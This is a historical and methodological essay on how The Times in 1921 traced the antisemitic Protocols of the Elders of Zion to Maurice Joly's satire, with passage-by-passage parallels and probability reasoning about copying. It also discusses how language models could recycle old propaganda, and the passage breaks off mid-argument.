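# Tracing propaganda to the texts it copies: the 1921 exposure of the Protocols of the Elders of Zion and machine-written disinformation

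## The forgery, its source and the questions a text comparison can answer

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* (the Protocols) is an antisemitic forgery from the Russian Empire. It is presented as a record of secret meetings where Jewish leaders planned to take over the world, with 24 short lectures on how to ruin governments, control the press and crown a Jewish king. The meetings never took place and the "Elders" never existed (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*). In August 1921, The Times showed in *The Truth About "The Protocols"* that much of the text paraphrased an 1864 French satire of the emperor Napoleon III that does not mention Jews.

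Whoever made the Protocols did the rewording by hand. Language models, programs that write text after training on enormous amounts of it, can now reword a stock of old propaganda in seconds for anyone who asks. Scholars use the term "text reuse" for taking wording, structure or content from an earlier text, whether or not the new author acknowledges it. Source-matching means comparing two texts side by side and showing, passage by passage, that one comes from the other. It worked in 1921, but even then it could prove less than one might think. The British quarrel over the Protocols in 1920 helps show why, because the people in it were often answering different questions.

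### From a St Petersburg newspaper to *The Jewish Peril*

The earliest known mention of the Protocols in print dates from April 1902, when Mikhail Menshikov, a conservative columnist on the St Petersburg newspaper *Novoye Vremya*, wrote that a society lady had pressed the document on him. He read some of it, doubted it and did not publish it. Pavel Krushevan published the text in the late summer of 1903, as a serial over nine issues of his newspaper *Znamya* ("The Banner"). A few months earlier there had been a pogrom in Kishinev, whose perpetrators, according to the Holocaust Memorial Museum, had repeatedly invoked Krushevan's name. In 1905 the religious writer Sergei Nilus put the Protocols at the end of his book on the coming of the Antichrist. Western readers knew the text through Nilus, and The Times took 1905 to be the year of first publication.

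Nilus gave several conflicting accounts of how he obtained the document. The British journalist Lucien Wolf (1921) counted three in *The Myth of the Jewish Menace in World Affairs*. In one, a woman stole the papers from a leading Freemason in France and passed them to a friend of Nilus. In another, the friend himself took them from the safes of a "Society of Zion", also in France. A later edition of Nilus's book said they were the secret proceedings of the 1897 Zionist congress in Basel. That congress had met in public, with many non-Jews present.

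Few people took much notice of the Protocols until 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized power and their opponents began using it to explain the revolution. Anti-Communist armies printed it during the civil war, and émigrés carried it west. Eyre and Spottiswoode published an anonymous English translation, *The Jewish Peril*, in London early in 1920.

The booklet quickly reached Parliament. On 29 March a member, Lieutenant-Colonel Malone, asked the Home Secretary to suppress it, describing it as a mutilated version of a Russian antisemitic document. In the written answer, printed in Hansard (1920), the record of parliamentary proceedings, the minister identified the booklet as a translation of Nilus's 1905 book. He added that he did not know what Nilus had intended by publishing it and that he had no legal power to act. The government had correctly traced the booklet to its immediate source, but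 this did not help it determine whether the text was genuine.

In May The Times ran an article asking whether the Protocols was authentic and, if it was a forgery, how the forger had foreseen so much. Both it and the weekly *Spectator* called for an investigation. History Today's *A Racist Forgery is Revealed* describes both papers' scepticism as "wrapped round a greater credulity", which seems fair. On 12 June The Spectator (1920) deplored the publication and called Wolf's suspicions of the pamphlet "by no means impossible". A week earlier, in *A Task for British Freemasons* (1920), the same paper had called the subject of secret revolutionary societies, Jewish or not, one of "immediate importance". The *Morning Post*, a conservative daily, expressed no such doubts. In July it filled some sixty columns with a theory that Jews, working through Freemasonry, had contrived the world's unrest,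 and offered the Protocols as the documentary proof.

### Joly's satire

Maurice Joly was a lawyer from the Jura who joined the Paris bar in 1859. By his own account, he got the idea for the *Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu* on an evening walk by the Pont Royal. The law forbade open criticism of Napoleon III, so Joly wrote his criticism as a conversation between two dead thinkers.

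In Joly's book, the ghosts of Machiavelli and Montesquieu meet on a desolate beach in the underworld and argue over whether a modern European country can still fall under a despot. Montesquieu, the French theorist of limited government, thinks the liberal spirit of the peoples is too strong. He argues his case properly in the first six of the 25 dialogues. In the seventh he lets Machiavelli explain how he would establish a despotism, and after that, as The Times observed, Montesquieu's replies grow briefer, weaker and "more and more exclamatory". Machiavelli describes, step by step, France under the Second Empire, with its muzzled newspapers, police spies, wasteful finances, foreign wars and the rebuilding of Paris. Joly expected readers to recognise the emperor and be appalled. But because he had written a complete programme of tyranny in a villain's first-person voice, a later writer could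 reuse it by changing only who the villain was.

The *Dialogue* came out anonymously in Brussels. Its preface is dated October 1864, though The Times puts publication in 1865. Smugglers took copies towards France, but police seized the books at the border and soon found the author. In April 1865 a court sent Joly to prison, for 15 months according to The Times and 18 according to other accounts. A second edition under his own name followed in 1868 but did not make him famous. He died in Paris in July 1878, apparently by suicide, 25 years before *Znamya* printed its serial.

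### Five questions

A reader of a suspicious text may want to know whether it was copied and from what, who wrote it, whether a machine wrote it, and whether its claims are true. People often confuse these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

Wolf, for instance, made good progress in tracing the copying but did not find the most important source, Joly's satire. He argued in 1920 that the Protocols imitated a chapter of *Biarritz*, an 1868 German novel by Hermann Goedsche in which Jewish leaders plot by night in a Prague cemetery. Antisemitic papers and pamphleteers had since reprinted the fictional speeches as fact. Wolf also compared the Protocols with the essays of Konstantin Pobedonostsev, a Russian statesman and a persecutor of Jews. Pobedonostsev complains that universal suffrage would shatter political power into "infinitesimal bits"; in the Protocols, a plan becomes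 worthless once the crowd has divided it into "as many parts as there are minds". The ideas are similar but the wording differs, so a sceptic could attribute the likeness to opinions that many reactionaries shared. Wolf was right that the text was a compilation and about the kind of literature behind it. But a comparison can only find sources among the books that someone thinks to check. In computing, this collection of possible sources is called the candidate corpus, and Wolf's did not include Joly's satire.

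Finding the source also does not identify the copyist. Even with Joly's book in hand, The Times could only point towards the Russian secret police. Later suggestions conflict. Hagemeister recounts in *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* how French weeklies announced in 1999 that the author was a journalist named Matvei Golovinskii, while De Michelis (2021) attributes the earliest known typescript, in *The Protocols of the Sages of Zion*, to the circle of another Russian, Georgy Butmi.

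A parallel passage can also be used to defend a forgery when the older text's author is uncertain. In June 1920 a reader answered Wolf in The Spectator's *The Jewish Peril* (1920) with an older letter that resembled the Protocols, written under the pseudonym "Piccolo-Tigre". The reader said that the letter's writer was a Jew and took the resemblance as a point in the pamphlet's favour. A week later The Spectator printed the retort that there was "absolutely nothing Jewish about the document". Wolf added in his book that even Gougenot des Mousseaux, the French author from whose work the reader had taken the letter, admitted that he did not know who Piccolo-Tigre was. Both sides could accept the resemblance, but its significance depended on who had written the letter, which a text comparison could not establish.

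Suppose, on the other hand, that the author is known. The French police knew within months who had written the *Dialogue*. That told them nothing about whether its picture of French finance was accurate, or whether Joly had done some borrowing of his own. (The Italian writer Umberto Eco later argued that he had, from a popular novel by Eugène Sue.)

Whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is copied or false, and it did not arise in 1920. People wrote the Protocols without machines, and it is both copied and false. A program that turns the day's rainfall figures into a weather report produces text that is neither. An AI-text detector estimates, without looking for a source, whether a machine wrote a passage, so even a perfect one would not tell a reader where the passage came from or whether to believe it.

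A forgery gives a false account of who made it, when or for what purpose, but it may contain any number of true sentences. The forger of the Protocols copied from Joly the point that a state which borrows at 5 per cent will, after 20 years, have paid the whole sum in interest and still owe it. The arithmetic is correct in both texts, but the Protocols give a false account of who is speaking. The charge of forgery concerns provenance, which covers the earlier texts that went into a document, the person or machine that wrote it, and the route by which it reached its readers.

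Some readers in 1921 used that gap to keep believing in the Protocols. On 20 August The Spectator (1921) accepted that the text was "in the main a free adaptation" of a French pamphlet. A week later, in The Spectator's *The "Protocols"* (1921), a correspondent called the discovery "most interesting" but said "it explains nothing". This is absurd if the document is supposed to record what Jewish leaders said, since Joly had written many of the speeches for his Machiavelli. But The Times had asked in 1920 how a forger could have foreseen the course of events, and someone who reads the Protocols as a prophecy can concede every parallel passage and still believe in it.

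### Two ways a language model can recycle a text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text so far and adding it. It learns to do this in training, when an automatic procedure runs it over a vast body of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The prompt is the material a user gives the trained model to work from, including any instructions.

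An older text can enter the output through the prompt. The operator pastes in an article or a chapter and asks for it in other words, in another language, or with a different country and a different enemy. A forger with Joly's book and a present-day model could produce something like the Protocols in an afternoon by asking the model to keep the argument, turn Machiavelli into a council of elders and cut Montesquieu. Some models can also search the web, and the pages a search returns go into the prompt too. In all these cases the new text is based on a particular document, and an investigator who finds that document can set the two side by side, as The Times did.

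The other route is through training. A model stores numbers adjusted during training rather than the texts themselves, but it can still reproduce a passage nearly word for word if the passage occurred often enough in those texts, and it reproduces themes and stock phrases far more easily. The Protocols has circulated online for decades, so someone who asks a model for a speech about the hidden rulers of the world's banks might get its motifs back without having heard of it or meaning to copy anything. The source may be one text or a blend of hundreds, and there may be no single passage to set beside the speech for comparison.

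If a model copied a text from its prompt, the operator holds the evidence and has good reason to delete it. If the model copied it from its training data, the company that built the model holds the evidence, and few outsiders can search it.

The forger of the Protocols left whole phrases of Joly's in place, which made the comparison easy. An operator can tell a model to leave none, and the investigator may have billions of web pages to search with no idea which to open. Which of the five questions today's methods can answer about reworded propaganda depends a good deal on what survives the rewording, perhaps the order of an argument, an odd example or a calculation about a loan at 5 per cent.

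## How The Times matched the Protocols to Joly's satire in 1921

In the summer of 1921 a Russian refugee in Constantinople brought a small French book to Philip Graves, the Times correspondent there, and told him it would prove that the Protocols were a plagiarism. Graves had never believed in the Protocols, because Nilus's account of how he got them struck him as too melodramatic and he thought that real "Learned Elders" would have devised a more intelligent scheme. But he did not believe the refugee until he had the book in his hands. His three articles ran on 16, 17 and 18 August, and the paper then reprinted them as a one-shilling pamphlet.

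### The book without a title page

Graves called his informant "Mr. X." and described him as a landowner with English connections, an Orthodox Christian and a constitutional monarchist. He had fled to Constantinople after the White armies lost South Russia. While General Denikin still held that region, Mr. X. had studied the Protocols and looked for an occult "Masonic" organisation of the kind they describe, but the only one he found was monarchist.

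He bought some old books in Constantinople from a former officer of the Okhrana, the tsarist political police, who had also fled there. One was a French volume of 324 pages without a title page. Someone had rebound it cheaply and, perhaps by mistake, put pages 315 to 322 after page 24. The preface was dated "Geneva, October 15, 1864", and the paper and type looked right for the 1860s or 1870s. The leather spine had the word "Joli" on it. The officer could not remember where he had got the book and did not think it important.

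Mr. X. was glancing at the book one day when he noticed that a passage resembled a phrase in the Protocols, which he knew from a French edition of 1920. Graves does not say which phrase it was. Mr. X. looked further and concluded that the Protocols were very largely a paraphrase of the book, just as a published Foreign Office telegram is a paraphrase of the original in cipher. Governments reworded such telegrams to stop anyone using the printed version to break the code. The forger had a similar reason to reword Joly but took much less care.

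The match began with luck, because Mr. X. knew one text well and happened to own the other. He reasoned that the French book must be rare, because anyone who had read it would have recognised it in the Protocols at once. The French police seized Joly's book at the border in the 1860s, which probably made the forger's copying harder to detect.

Graves had the book but not its title. He called it the "Geneva Dialogues", after the dateline of the preface, and published a physical description in the hope that someone could identify it. He also sent the volume to London. By 18 August The Times had found a complete copy in the British Museum, which gave the title as *Dialogue aux Enfers entre Machiavel et Montesquieu*, the place as Brussels, and the author only as "a Contemporary". The "Joli" on the binding of Graves's copy was evidently Joly misspelt, so whoever ordered the binding seems to have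 known who wrote the anonymous book. The spine also bore the letters "A.S.". On the weak evidence of these initials, the paper suggested that the book might have belonged to Alexander Sukhotin, the official from whom Nilus said he had received the manuscript, and that the forger might have worked from this copy.

The museum's copy mattered more because, without it, a believer could have replied that the French book was a later fake, made to discredit the Protocols. Graves insisted that nobody who had seen the volume could think it a fake, but with a second copy in a public collection, readers did not have to rely on his word. The museum held the forgery as well as its main source. The American journalist Herman Bernstein (1921) mentions in *The History of a Lie* that promoters of the Protocols had been announcing "triumphantly" that the British Museum owned a copy of Nilus's 1905 book.

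### Who Mr. X. was and what he wanted

Hagemeister identifies Mr. X. as Mikhail Raslovlev (1892–1987), a Russian nobleman and monarchist. The Swiss Jewish communities that went to court in Bern in the 1930s over the distribution of the Protocols already knew his name, but it remained secret until the British historian Colin Holmes published his findings in *New light on the "Protocols of Zion"* (1977). EHRI's *Antisemitic forgery revealed by Russian*, a catalogue entry for a 1978 *Jewish Chronicle* report, credits Holmes with finding the name, spelled Michael Raslovleff, in the archive of *The Times*.

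Hagemeister places the handover in August 1921. Graves would then have had barely two weeks to study the book, write three articles and get everything to London, so Raslovlev may well have approached him earlier. Peter Grose writes in his 1994 biography of Allen Dulles, the future CIA director, that The Times gave the refugee a loan which neither side expected him to repay, and that he refused to let the paper identify him. Grose also writes that Dulles, then at the American embassy in Constantinople, found the man and referred him to the newspaper. Graves does not mention this introduction in his articles.

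Raslovlev said he chose to give his discovery to Graves so that it would not help the Jews against their opponents. He added that he had never been a friend of the Jews.

The source was anonymous and took money, but this did little to weaken the story because the evidence was two printed books that other people could compare. His prejudices, if anything, make the story more credible, since he had no wish to help Jews and was exposing a text that many of his fellow émigrés found useful. Graves later vouched for the articles in a sworn statement addressed to the Bern court in October 1934. AIM25, a catalogue of archives in London, lists a copy.

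### Two books in nearly the same order

Graves found that Dialogues 1 to 17 generally correspond to Protocols 1 to 19, though the divisions do not line up exactly. The seventh dialogue, for example, corresponds to the fifth, sixth and seventh Protocols and part of the eighth. The forger skipped seven pages at the start, in which the two ghosts exchange compliments, and began copying at page 8, where Machiavelli declares that the evil instinct in mankind is stronger than the good.

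Graves gave page numbers in both books for most of his parallels. For the Protocols he used the fourth English edition, published by the Britons, an antisemitic society in London. The main parallels are listed below in the order they appear in Joly's book.

| Page in Joly's *Dialogue* | Page in the English Protocols | What the passages share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | Evil instincts outweigh good ones; men are beasts of prey |
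| 9 | 2 | The tricks of war are fair against an enemy at home |
| 43 | 15 | The peoples are mean and put up with despots |
| 63 | 20 | A Latin quotation about kings |
| 135–136 | 41 | A tax on short books |
| 141 | 43 | The press has many arms, like Vishnu |
| 145–146 | 44 | Journalists keep one another's secrets, like Freemasons |
| 159 | 51 | Sulla goes unharmed in Italy |
| 207 | 65 | The government has many arms, like Vishnu |
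| 250 | 77 | The cost of a loan at 5 per cent |

The page numbers of the matching passages rise together in the two books. After the opening, each page of the English Protocols corresponds to roughly three pages of Joly, through the passage on the loan. Graves chose these examples, so they cannot show what share of the text is borrowed. But someone who had absorbed Joly's ideas, or who shared them, would be unlikely to mention Vishnu, the journalists, Sulla and Vishnu again in the same order. The forger seems to have worked through an open copy of Joly's book from front to back.

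He did jump ahead at least once. The 18th Protocol paraphrases parts of the 17th dialogue but also borrows a phrase from the 25th and last, where Joly has the oppressed man say "Si le Roi le savait" ("If the King knew"). In the Protocol, the Elders want their subjects to say "If only the King knew about it".

The last five Protocols borrow less. Graves thought the forger had run short of usable material. Joly's later dialogues describe how the French government managed its money and what Napoleon III did between 1852 and 1864, which was little help in inventing the plans of a future Jewish king. The forger therefore had "to show a little originality" in the Elders' financial programme, and Graves did not find the result very convincing. Even so, one of the closest parallels, the loan, comes from these five Protocols.

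Graves counted "fully 50 paragraphs" in the Protocols that simply paraphrase Joly. He printed about ten passages at length, so newspaper readers had to take the rest on trust unless they checked the books themselves.

### Four parallels

In one of the fullest parallels, Joly's Machiavelli says Montesquieu does not know "the unbounded meanness of the peoples". He says they grovel before force, show the weak no pity, punish faults and indulge crimes. He adds that they cannot bear the contradictions of a free government, yet endure like martyrs "the violence of an audacious despotism". In the Protocols, the Elders make the same charges against the "Christian peoples" in the same order, including the one about audacious despotism.

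Both passages end with the same joke. In Joly's version, peoples forgive their masters for deeds "for the least of which they would have beheaded twenty constitutional kings". In the Protocols, they would have "murdered twenty kings". Joly's version is better because the word "constitutional" makes it more than a complaint about ungrateful subjects. The French had guillotined Louis XVI, who had accepted a constitution, and were now putting up with an emperor who silenced them.

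Vishnu, the Hindu god, appears twice in each book. In Joly's book, Machiavelli says that the press he means to control "will have a hundred arms" reaching out to every shade of opinion. In the Protocols, the newspapers have "hundreds of hands", each feeling the pulse of public opinion. Some 66 pages later in Joly's book, Montesquieu returns to the image, saying that each of Machiavelli's fingers "touches a spring". In the English edition of the Protocols, the Elders return to it 22 pages later and promise that each of their government's hundred hands will hold "one spring of the social machinery of State".

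Graves contrasted the Vishnu parallel with one about Sulla, the Roman general who had his opponents killed and later gave up power. Joly writes that after covering Italy with blood, Sulla returned to Rome "as a simple citizen" and nobody dared to touch a hair of his head. The passage Graves quotes from the Protocols includes the blood and the untouched hair but omits the return to private life, which was the surprising part. Graves admitted that a believer in the Protocols might call this parallel a coincidence, since every schoolboy had heard of Sulla. He did not accept that explanation for Vishnu, since two writers are much less likely to independently choose the same unusual comparison than the same famous name.

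The fourth parallel is a calculation about government borrowing. At 5 per cent a year, the interest paid equals the original loan after 20 years, twice the loan after 40 and three times the loan after 60, and the state still owes the full loan. Anyone can work this out, but both texts first define a loan as an issue of government paper that carries an obligation to pay interest, then use the same rate and the same three steps, and end with the same unpaid debt. The Protocols add that the government will have paid the money "unnecessarily".

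The forger also copied practical details. Joly's Machiavelli wants to extend the newspaper tax to books of fewer than 200 or 300 pages. He expects this to reduce the number of pamphlets and drive their authors to write long, expensive works that hardly anyone would read. The Elders set their limit at 300 pages, double the tax below it and expect the same result.

### What the forger changed

The biggest change was to the speakers. The forger replaced Machiavelli with Jewish Elders and removed Montesquieu as a character, but gave the Elders lines from both sides of the argument. In Joly's book, Montesquieu, not Machiavelli, explains the loan and makes the second comparison with Vishnu.

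Cutting the opponent also turned a debate into a lecture, a strange form for the minutes of a meeting. Fyodor Rodichev, a Russian liberal and former Duma member, had noticed the problem before Graves's articles appeared. In a comment that Bernstein prints, he objects that the Protocols "are not protocols at all, but a monograph".

Joly's despot resembles Napoleon III, while the Elders' despot will be a hereditary Jewish king descended from David. Joly's fickle masses become the *goyim*, or Gentiles. Elsewhere the forger kept Joly's plan and added a last step. Joly's Machiavelli intends to stir up hatred of the Catholic Church and then protect the Pope in order to control him, much as Napoleon III had done in Italy. The Elders also plan to appear as the Vatican's protectors when the mob attacks it, but as Graves reads the passage, they will then destroy the Church.

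One passage of the Protocols mentions Darwin, Marx and Nietzsche together, which The Times took as an attempt to be "up to date". The reference to Nietzsche, at least, cannot have come from Joly, because Nietzsche turned 20 on the date of Joly's preface.

Graves found that the two books flatly disagree on only one subject, the ruler's private life. Joly's Machiavelli thinks that love affairs do a sovereign no harm and win him the sympathy of "the fairest half of his subjects". The Protocols end by declaring that "Our Sovereign must be irreproachable."

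Apart from these changes, Graves saw no serious effort to disguise the copying. The forger had kept whole phrases and the development of the argument. Graves thought the forger had worked in a hurry and was perhaps a minor writer employed by the court or the Okhrana.

### A translation beside a translation

Translation may have made the parallels in The Times look closer or less close than they were in the original languages. One column came from an English version of the Russian text of the Protocols. The other was translated from Joly's French, presumably by Graves himself, and the translator already knew that it was supposed to resemble the Protocols.

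A translator who has the Protocols open while translating Joly can make the two texts sound more alike without meaning to cheat. In the loan parallel, the paper in the Protocols "entails an obligation to pay interest", and Joly's bonds are issued "entailing" the same obligation. There were surely other ways to translate Joly's sentence, but the wording of the Protocols made "entail" the obvious choice. Wolf's comparison with Pobedonostsev was less open to this problem because Wolf used an existing English translation by Robert Crozier Long, who had not been trying to match it to another text.

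The Protocols reached English through Russian, and wording tends to drift each time a text changes language, so the English version may be further from Joly than the Russian was. Joly's Vishnu offers his hands to every opinion, while the Vishnu in the Protocols feels a pulse. Joly's Machiavelli cares for what is "useful and necessary", where the Protocols have "profitable" instead of "useful". From the English alone, nobody can tell whether the forger or a translator made such changes.

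According to Bernstein, a 1907 edition under Butmi's name contains a statement that its translator had translated the text from French into Russian in 1901. People who published the Protocols often lied about the text's origin, so this is weak evidence. If it were true, some of what looks like paraphrase could be Joly's own French wording, changed by translation into and out of Russian.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the English wording. Numbers, names and the order of topics survive almost any translation, and so does Latin, which translators leave alone. Joly quotes "per me reges regnant" ("by me kings reign") from the Latin Bible, and the French edition of the Protocols gives it correctly. The English edition has "regunt" instead of "regnant", an error introduced somewhere along the way.

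Mr. X. found the match by comparing Joly's French with a French translation of the Russian Protocols, whose translator had presumably never heard of Joly. The best check on the match is that at least one phrase was still recognisable after one person had translated it into Russian and another had translated it back into French. Graves's articles do not compare Joly's French directly with the Russian text, which would be necessary to judge properly how close they are.

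### What Wolf and Bernstein had already found

Wolf had already put the Protocols into parallel columns in 1920, before Graves did. A reader's letter in *The Spectator* in August 1921 said that a Mrs. Webster had used the same method after Wolf to show that the text was full of plagiarisms. This was evidently Nesta Webster, who herself believed in conspiracies by secret societies. The *Morning Post* had used her as an authority for its own theory.

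Wolf followed the graveyard scene in Goedsche's novel *Biarritz* from one publication to the next. In the novel, two men overhear the "Elect of Israel", who meet once a century in Prague, worship the Golden Calf and explain in turn how gold and the press will give them control of the world. In the early 1880s German antisemites circulated versions of these speeches as fact. In 1893 two of their papers printed one as a rabbi's genuine speech, but carelessly named their source as the memoirs of "Sir John Retcliffe", which was Goedsche's pen name. A Czech translation appeared in Prague in 1901. When the police confiscated it, a deputy put the whole text into a parliamentary question. In 1912 German papers ran the speech again, this time as a stenographic report of a recent congress in Lemberg.

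Wolf tried to work out which version Nilus had used and settled on the Czech one, because it blends the money power with fake socialism as the Protocols do, whereas Goedsche had kept them apart. Nilus also said that he had received his manuscript in 1901, the year of the Czech pamphlet. Wolf's argument is not quite consistent. He counts the absence of the Golden Calf as another sign of the Czech text, but he calls that text a literal translation of a German one in which the conspirators still worship the calf.

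The passages Wolf set side by side are much less alike than Graves's. In the Czech text the rabbi tells his people to "simulate a zeal for the social questions". In the Protocols the Elders plan to "appear as though we were the liberators of the labouring man". The trick is the same, but the passages share hardly any wording. Wolf's extract from the Protocols also joins five separate pieces. A reader could accept that both texts belonged to the same tradition without accepting that one writer had copied the other.

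Wolf still confidently called the Protocols "an amplified imitation of Goedsche's handiwork" and said they had been adapted to the Russian revolution of 1905. They cannot have been adapted to that revolution, since Krushevan had printed the text in 1903. The Joly in Wolf's list of earlier conspiracy writers is Crétineau-Joly, who has nothing to do with the satire.

Bernstein published his book in New York in February 1921, six months before Graves's articles, and reached much the same result. He argued that Goedsche wrote the scene as fiction, others turned it into the rabbi's speech, and the speech became the basis of the Protocols. He also pointed out that the promoters' reasoning was circular, because they cited the speech as evidence that the Protocols were genuine when, by his account, the Protocols came from the speech.

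This work was still useful after Joly's book was identified as a source. The *Dialogue* contains no Jews, council or stolen minutes. Goedsche's story and the texts derived from it could have supplied the idea of Jewish leaders explaining their plot in secret, while Joly's book supplied much of what they say. An Arab News account of the exposure quotes a description of Joly's book as "the main basis of the forgery", to which the forger added material from other sources.

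### How much of the Protocols comes from Joly

In *Warrant for Genocide* (1967), long the standard work on the Protocols, the British historian Norman Cohn counted some 160 passages based on Joly, about two-fifths of the Protocols' text. This need not contradict Graves's figure of 50, because Graves counted paragraphs, and one paragraph can contain several borrowed passages.

Hagemeister thinks Cohn did basically no independent research. He quotes a letter in which Cohn's wife Vera agreed that one witness to the origin of the Protocols was a "swindler" but thought his story too "picturesque" to leave out. This is a good reason to distrust Cohn on who wrote the text, but there is less reason to distrust his count, because anyone with the two books can check it.

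De Michelis's study of the early Russian editions gives far lower figures. He found that identifiable phrases from Joly make up 4 per cent of the first half of the first edition and 12 per cent of the second half. Much of the gap probably comes from what each scholar counted. A paragraph that follows Joly's argument but keeps only a few of his words can count in full as a passage based on Joly, while only those few words count as identifiable phrases.

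De Michelis notes that later editions, including most of the translations, quote Joly at greater length than the first one does. Either Krushevan printed a shortened text in 1903 or someone went back to Joly's book afterwards. Either way, Graves worked from translations made in 1920, so his version of the Protocols probably contained more of Joly than the one the first Russian readers saw.

All these figures come from people reading the books and deciding what to count. Nobody appears to have published a computer comparison of the two texts. Such a comparison would have to match French against Russian, treat the editions of 1903, 1905 and later separately, and use an explicit rule for what counts as a borrowing. Neither Graves nor The Times gave such a rule for the "fully 50 paragraphs".

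## What shared passages prove, and what they leave open

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference that Graves saw between the Sulla parallel and the Vishnu one. It is the probability of a resemblance if one writer copied the other, divided by the probability of the same resemblance if the two wrote independently:

likelihood ratio = P(resemblance, if copied) ÷ P(resemblance, if independent)

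A ratio of 1 means the resemblance isn't evidence for or against copying, because it would appear just as often without copying as with it. A ratio above 1 supports copying, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

### Sulla and Vishnu in numbers

Graves gave no probabilities, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose a forger paraphrasing Joly keeps any given illustration of Joly's 30 per cent of the time, and 3 in 100 people who write about despotism without having seen Joly's book mention that nobody touched Sulla. The ratio for Sulla is then 0.3 ÷ 0.03, or 10. If only 1 in 10,000 of those writers would compare a controlled press to Vishnu, the ratio for Vishnu is 0.3 ÷ 0.0001, or 3,000.

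The probability of copying depends on how plausible copying was beforehand as well as on these ratios. Multiplying the earlier odds by a ratio gives the new odds. Someone who picks up an obscure French book with no reason to suspect it might put the odds that the Protocols copy it at 1 to 10,000. The mention of Vishnu, with its ratio of 3,000, raises those odds to 3,000 to 10,000, so copying is still less likely than not. People often skip this step when they hear that an unrelated writer had one chance in 10,000 of mentioning Vishnu, and conclude that there is only one chance in 10,000 that the writer was unrelated.

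The mention of Sulla multiplies the odds by another 10, making them 3 to 1 in favour of copying. Multiplying is reasonable if an independent writer who thinks of Sulla is no more likely than any other to think of Vishnu, and if a copyist who keeps one name is no more likely than any other copyist to keep the second.

Vishnu appears a second time in each book, but the second match is weaker evidence than the first, because a writer who is pleased with a comparison may well reuse it. Suppose that 1 in 20 independent writers who had used Vishnu once would use him again, and that a copyist who had kept the first mention would keep the second half the time. The second match then has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10, and the odds come to 30 to 1. Multiplying by 3,000 again would give odds of 9,000 to 1, which overstates the evidence 300 times. A reader can multiply ratios as they stand only if, whether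 or not there was copying, finding one resemblance leaves the chance of the next unchanged. Otherwise the reader has to ask how surprising each new resemblance is, given the ones already counted.

The long parallel about the meanness of the peoples needs the same care. Both versions say that the people are hard on faults and then that they are soft on crimes. These two matches are not independent, because a writer who has written the first half of that contrast is more likely to write the second.

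Historians can overrate a resemblance too. The writer Konrad Heiden told a story about Alfred Rosenberg, later the leading Nazi ideologue, as a student in Moscow in 1917. A stranger came into his room, laid a book containing the Protocols on the table and left without a word. Hagemeister says that this paraphrases Graves's story about Mr. X. But Mr. X. did not vanish, and he told Graves exactly what the book would prove. Both stories have a mysterious person with a book, but that resemblance is weak evidence of copying because it is so general, more like the shared reference to Sulla than the one to Vishnu.

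### Order, mistakes and leftovers

The ten parallels that appear in the same order in both texts could have been arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so the match would be almost impossible if the forger had ordered them at random. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because a plan for a dictatorship has something like a natural order. Many writers would begin with human wickedness and discuss government loans later, though the references to Sulla and Vishnu have no natural place.

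Shared mistakes are often better evidence of copying than shared truths. The loan calculation is right in both books, so two people could have done it separately. If both had wrongly said that interest at 5 per cent equals the loan after 25 years, coincidence would be much harder to believe. Scholars who study handwritten copies of old texts rely on this. When two manuscripts share a mistake that two scribes would be unlikely to make independently, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from an earlier copy that contained it.

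Umberto Eco's novel *The Prague Cemetery* (2010) contains a mistake that can help identify a later writer's source. Eugène Sue, the French novelist whom Eco accused Joly of copying, has the head of the Jesuits, Father Roothaan, write a letter to a subordinate named Rodin. Librarians in Bologna point out in Biblioteca dell'Archiginnasio's *Eugène Sue, I misteri del popolo (1868-1870)* that Eco's novel twice makes Rodin the sender. Anyone who now repeats that mistake has probably taken the letter from Eco rather than Sue.

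A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when it is easy to make. A quiz question in the Quizbowl Stats archive names *The Mysteries of Paris* as the Sue novel that Joly is supposed to have plagiarised. The letter is in a later and less famous book, *Les Mystères du peuple* ("The Mysteries of the People"). Other pages online give the same wrong title. Their writers may have copied it from one another, but they could also have made the mistake independently, because Sue's best-known book would come to mind first.

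Copied texts can also keep details that fit only the original setting. The Elders are planning to rule the world, but their example of how journalists protect one another is "French journalism", because Joly was writing about France. The second mention of Vishnu is also left over from Joly, whose Montesquieu says "Now I understand the figure of the god Vishnu" in answer to Machiavelli. The Elders have nobody to answer, so they introduce the god again. The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg (2006), in *Rappresentare il nemico*, attributes this repetition to the forger's carelessness.

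Leftovers like these help to show who copied whom, which the likelihood ratio cannot do because a resemblance is the same in both directions. Dates are usually simpler evidence, and Joly's satire was in print almost forty years before the Protocols. A text can be written long before it is printed, but the Protocols mention a president with "some Panama" in his past. Ginzburg takes this to mean Émile Loubet, who had been caught up in the Panama Canal scandal before he became president of France on 18 February 1899, so at least that passage must be later than his election. This rules out the claim by some promoters of the Protocols that the plan goes back to Solomon's Jerusalem in 929 BC.

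Joly's satire mentions Jews once, with hostility, although it is often said not to mention them at all. In the fourth dialogue, Machiavelli describes societies that worship only gold and whose commercial morals rival those of the Jews they take as models. Ginzburg points out that the Protocols reuse the passage but leave out the Jews. A forger turning Machiavelli into a council of Jewish Elders had an obvious reason to cut the remark. This difference alone would not show which text copied the other, since a French satirist of the 1860s could just as well have added the insult. The passages about Vishnu and the French journalists are better evidence.

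### Common sources and the case of Eugène Sue

Two texts can closely resemble each other even if neither writer saw the other's work, because both drew on a third text. A high likelihood ratio does not rule this out, because it compares copying with independence, and two writers who used the same source are not independent.

We can test whether Joly and the forger both copied an older book by looking for details that such a book could not have contained. Joly included the plan to pose as the Vatican's protector because his target was Napoleon III. An older book that supplied both writers would also have had to attack Napoleon III, and to contain the same mention of Vishnu and the same tax on short books. Nobody has produced such a book, and Joly's book accounts for the parallels without one.

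Eco's accusation against Joly is a good test of these rules. He wrote in *Six Walks in the Fictional Woods* (1994) that Joly had taken at least seven pages from Sue. Sue's *Les Mystères du peuple* came out between 1849 and 1857, early enough for Joly to have copied from it. The subjects are also similar, since Roothaan's letter sets out a Jesuit plot in detail, as Joly's Machiavelli sets out a despotism.

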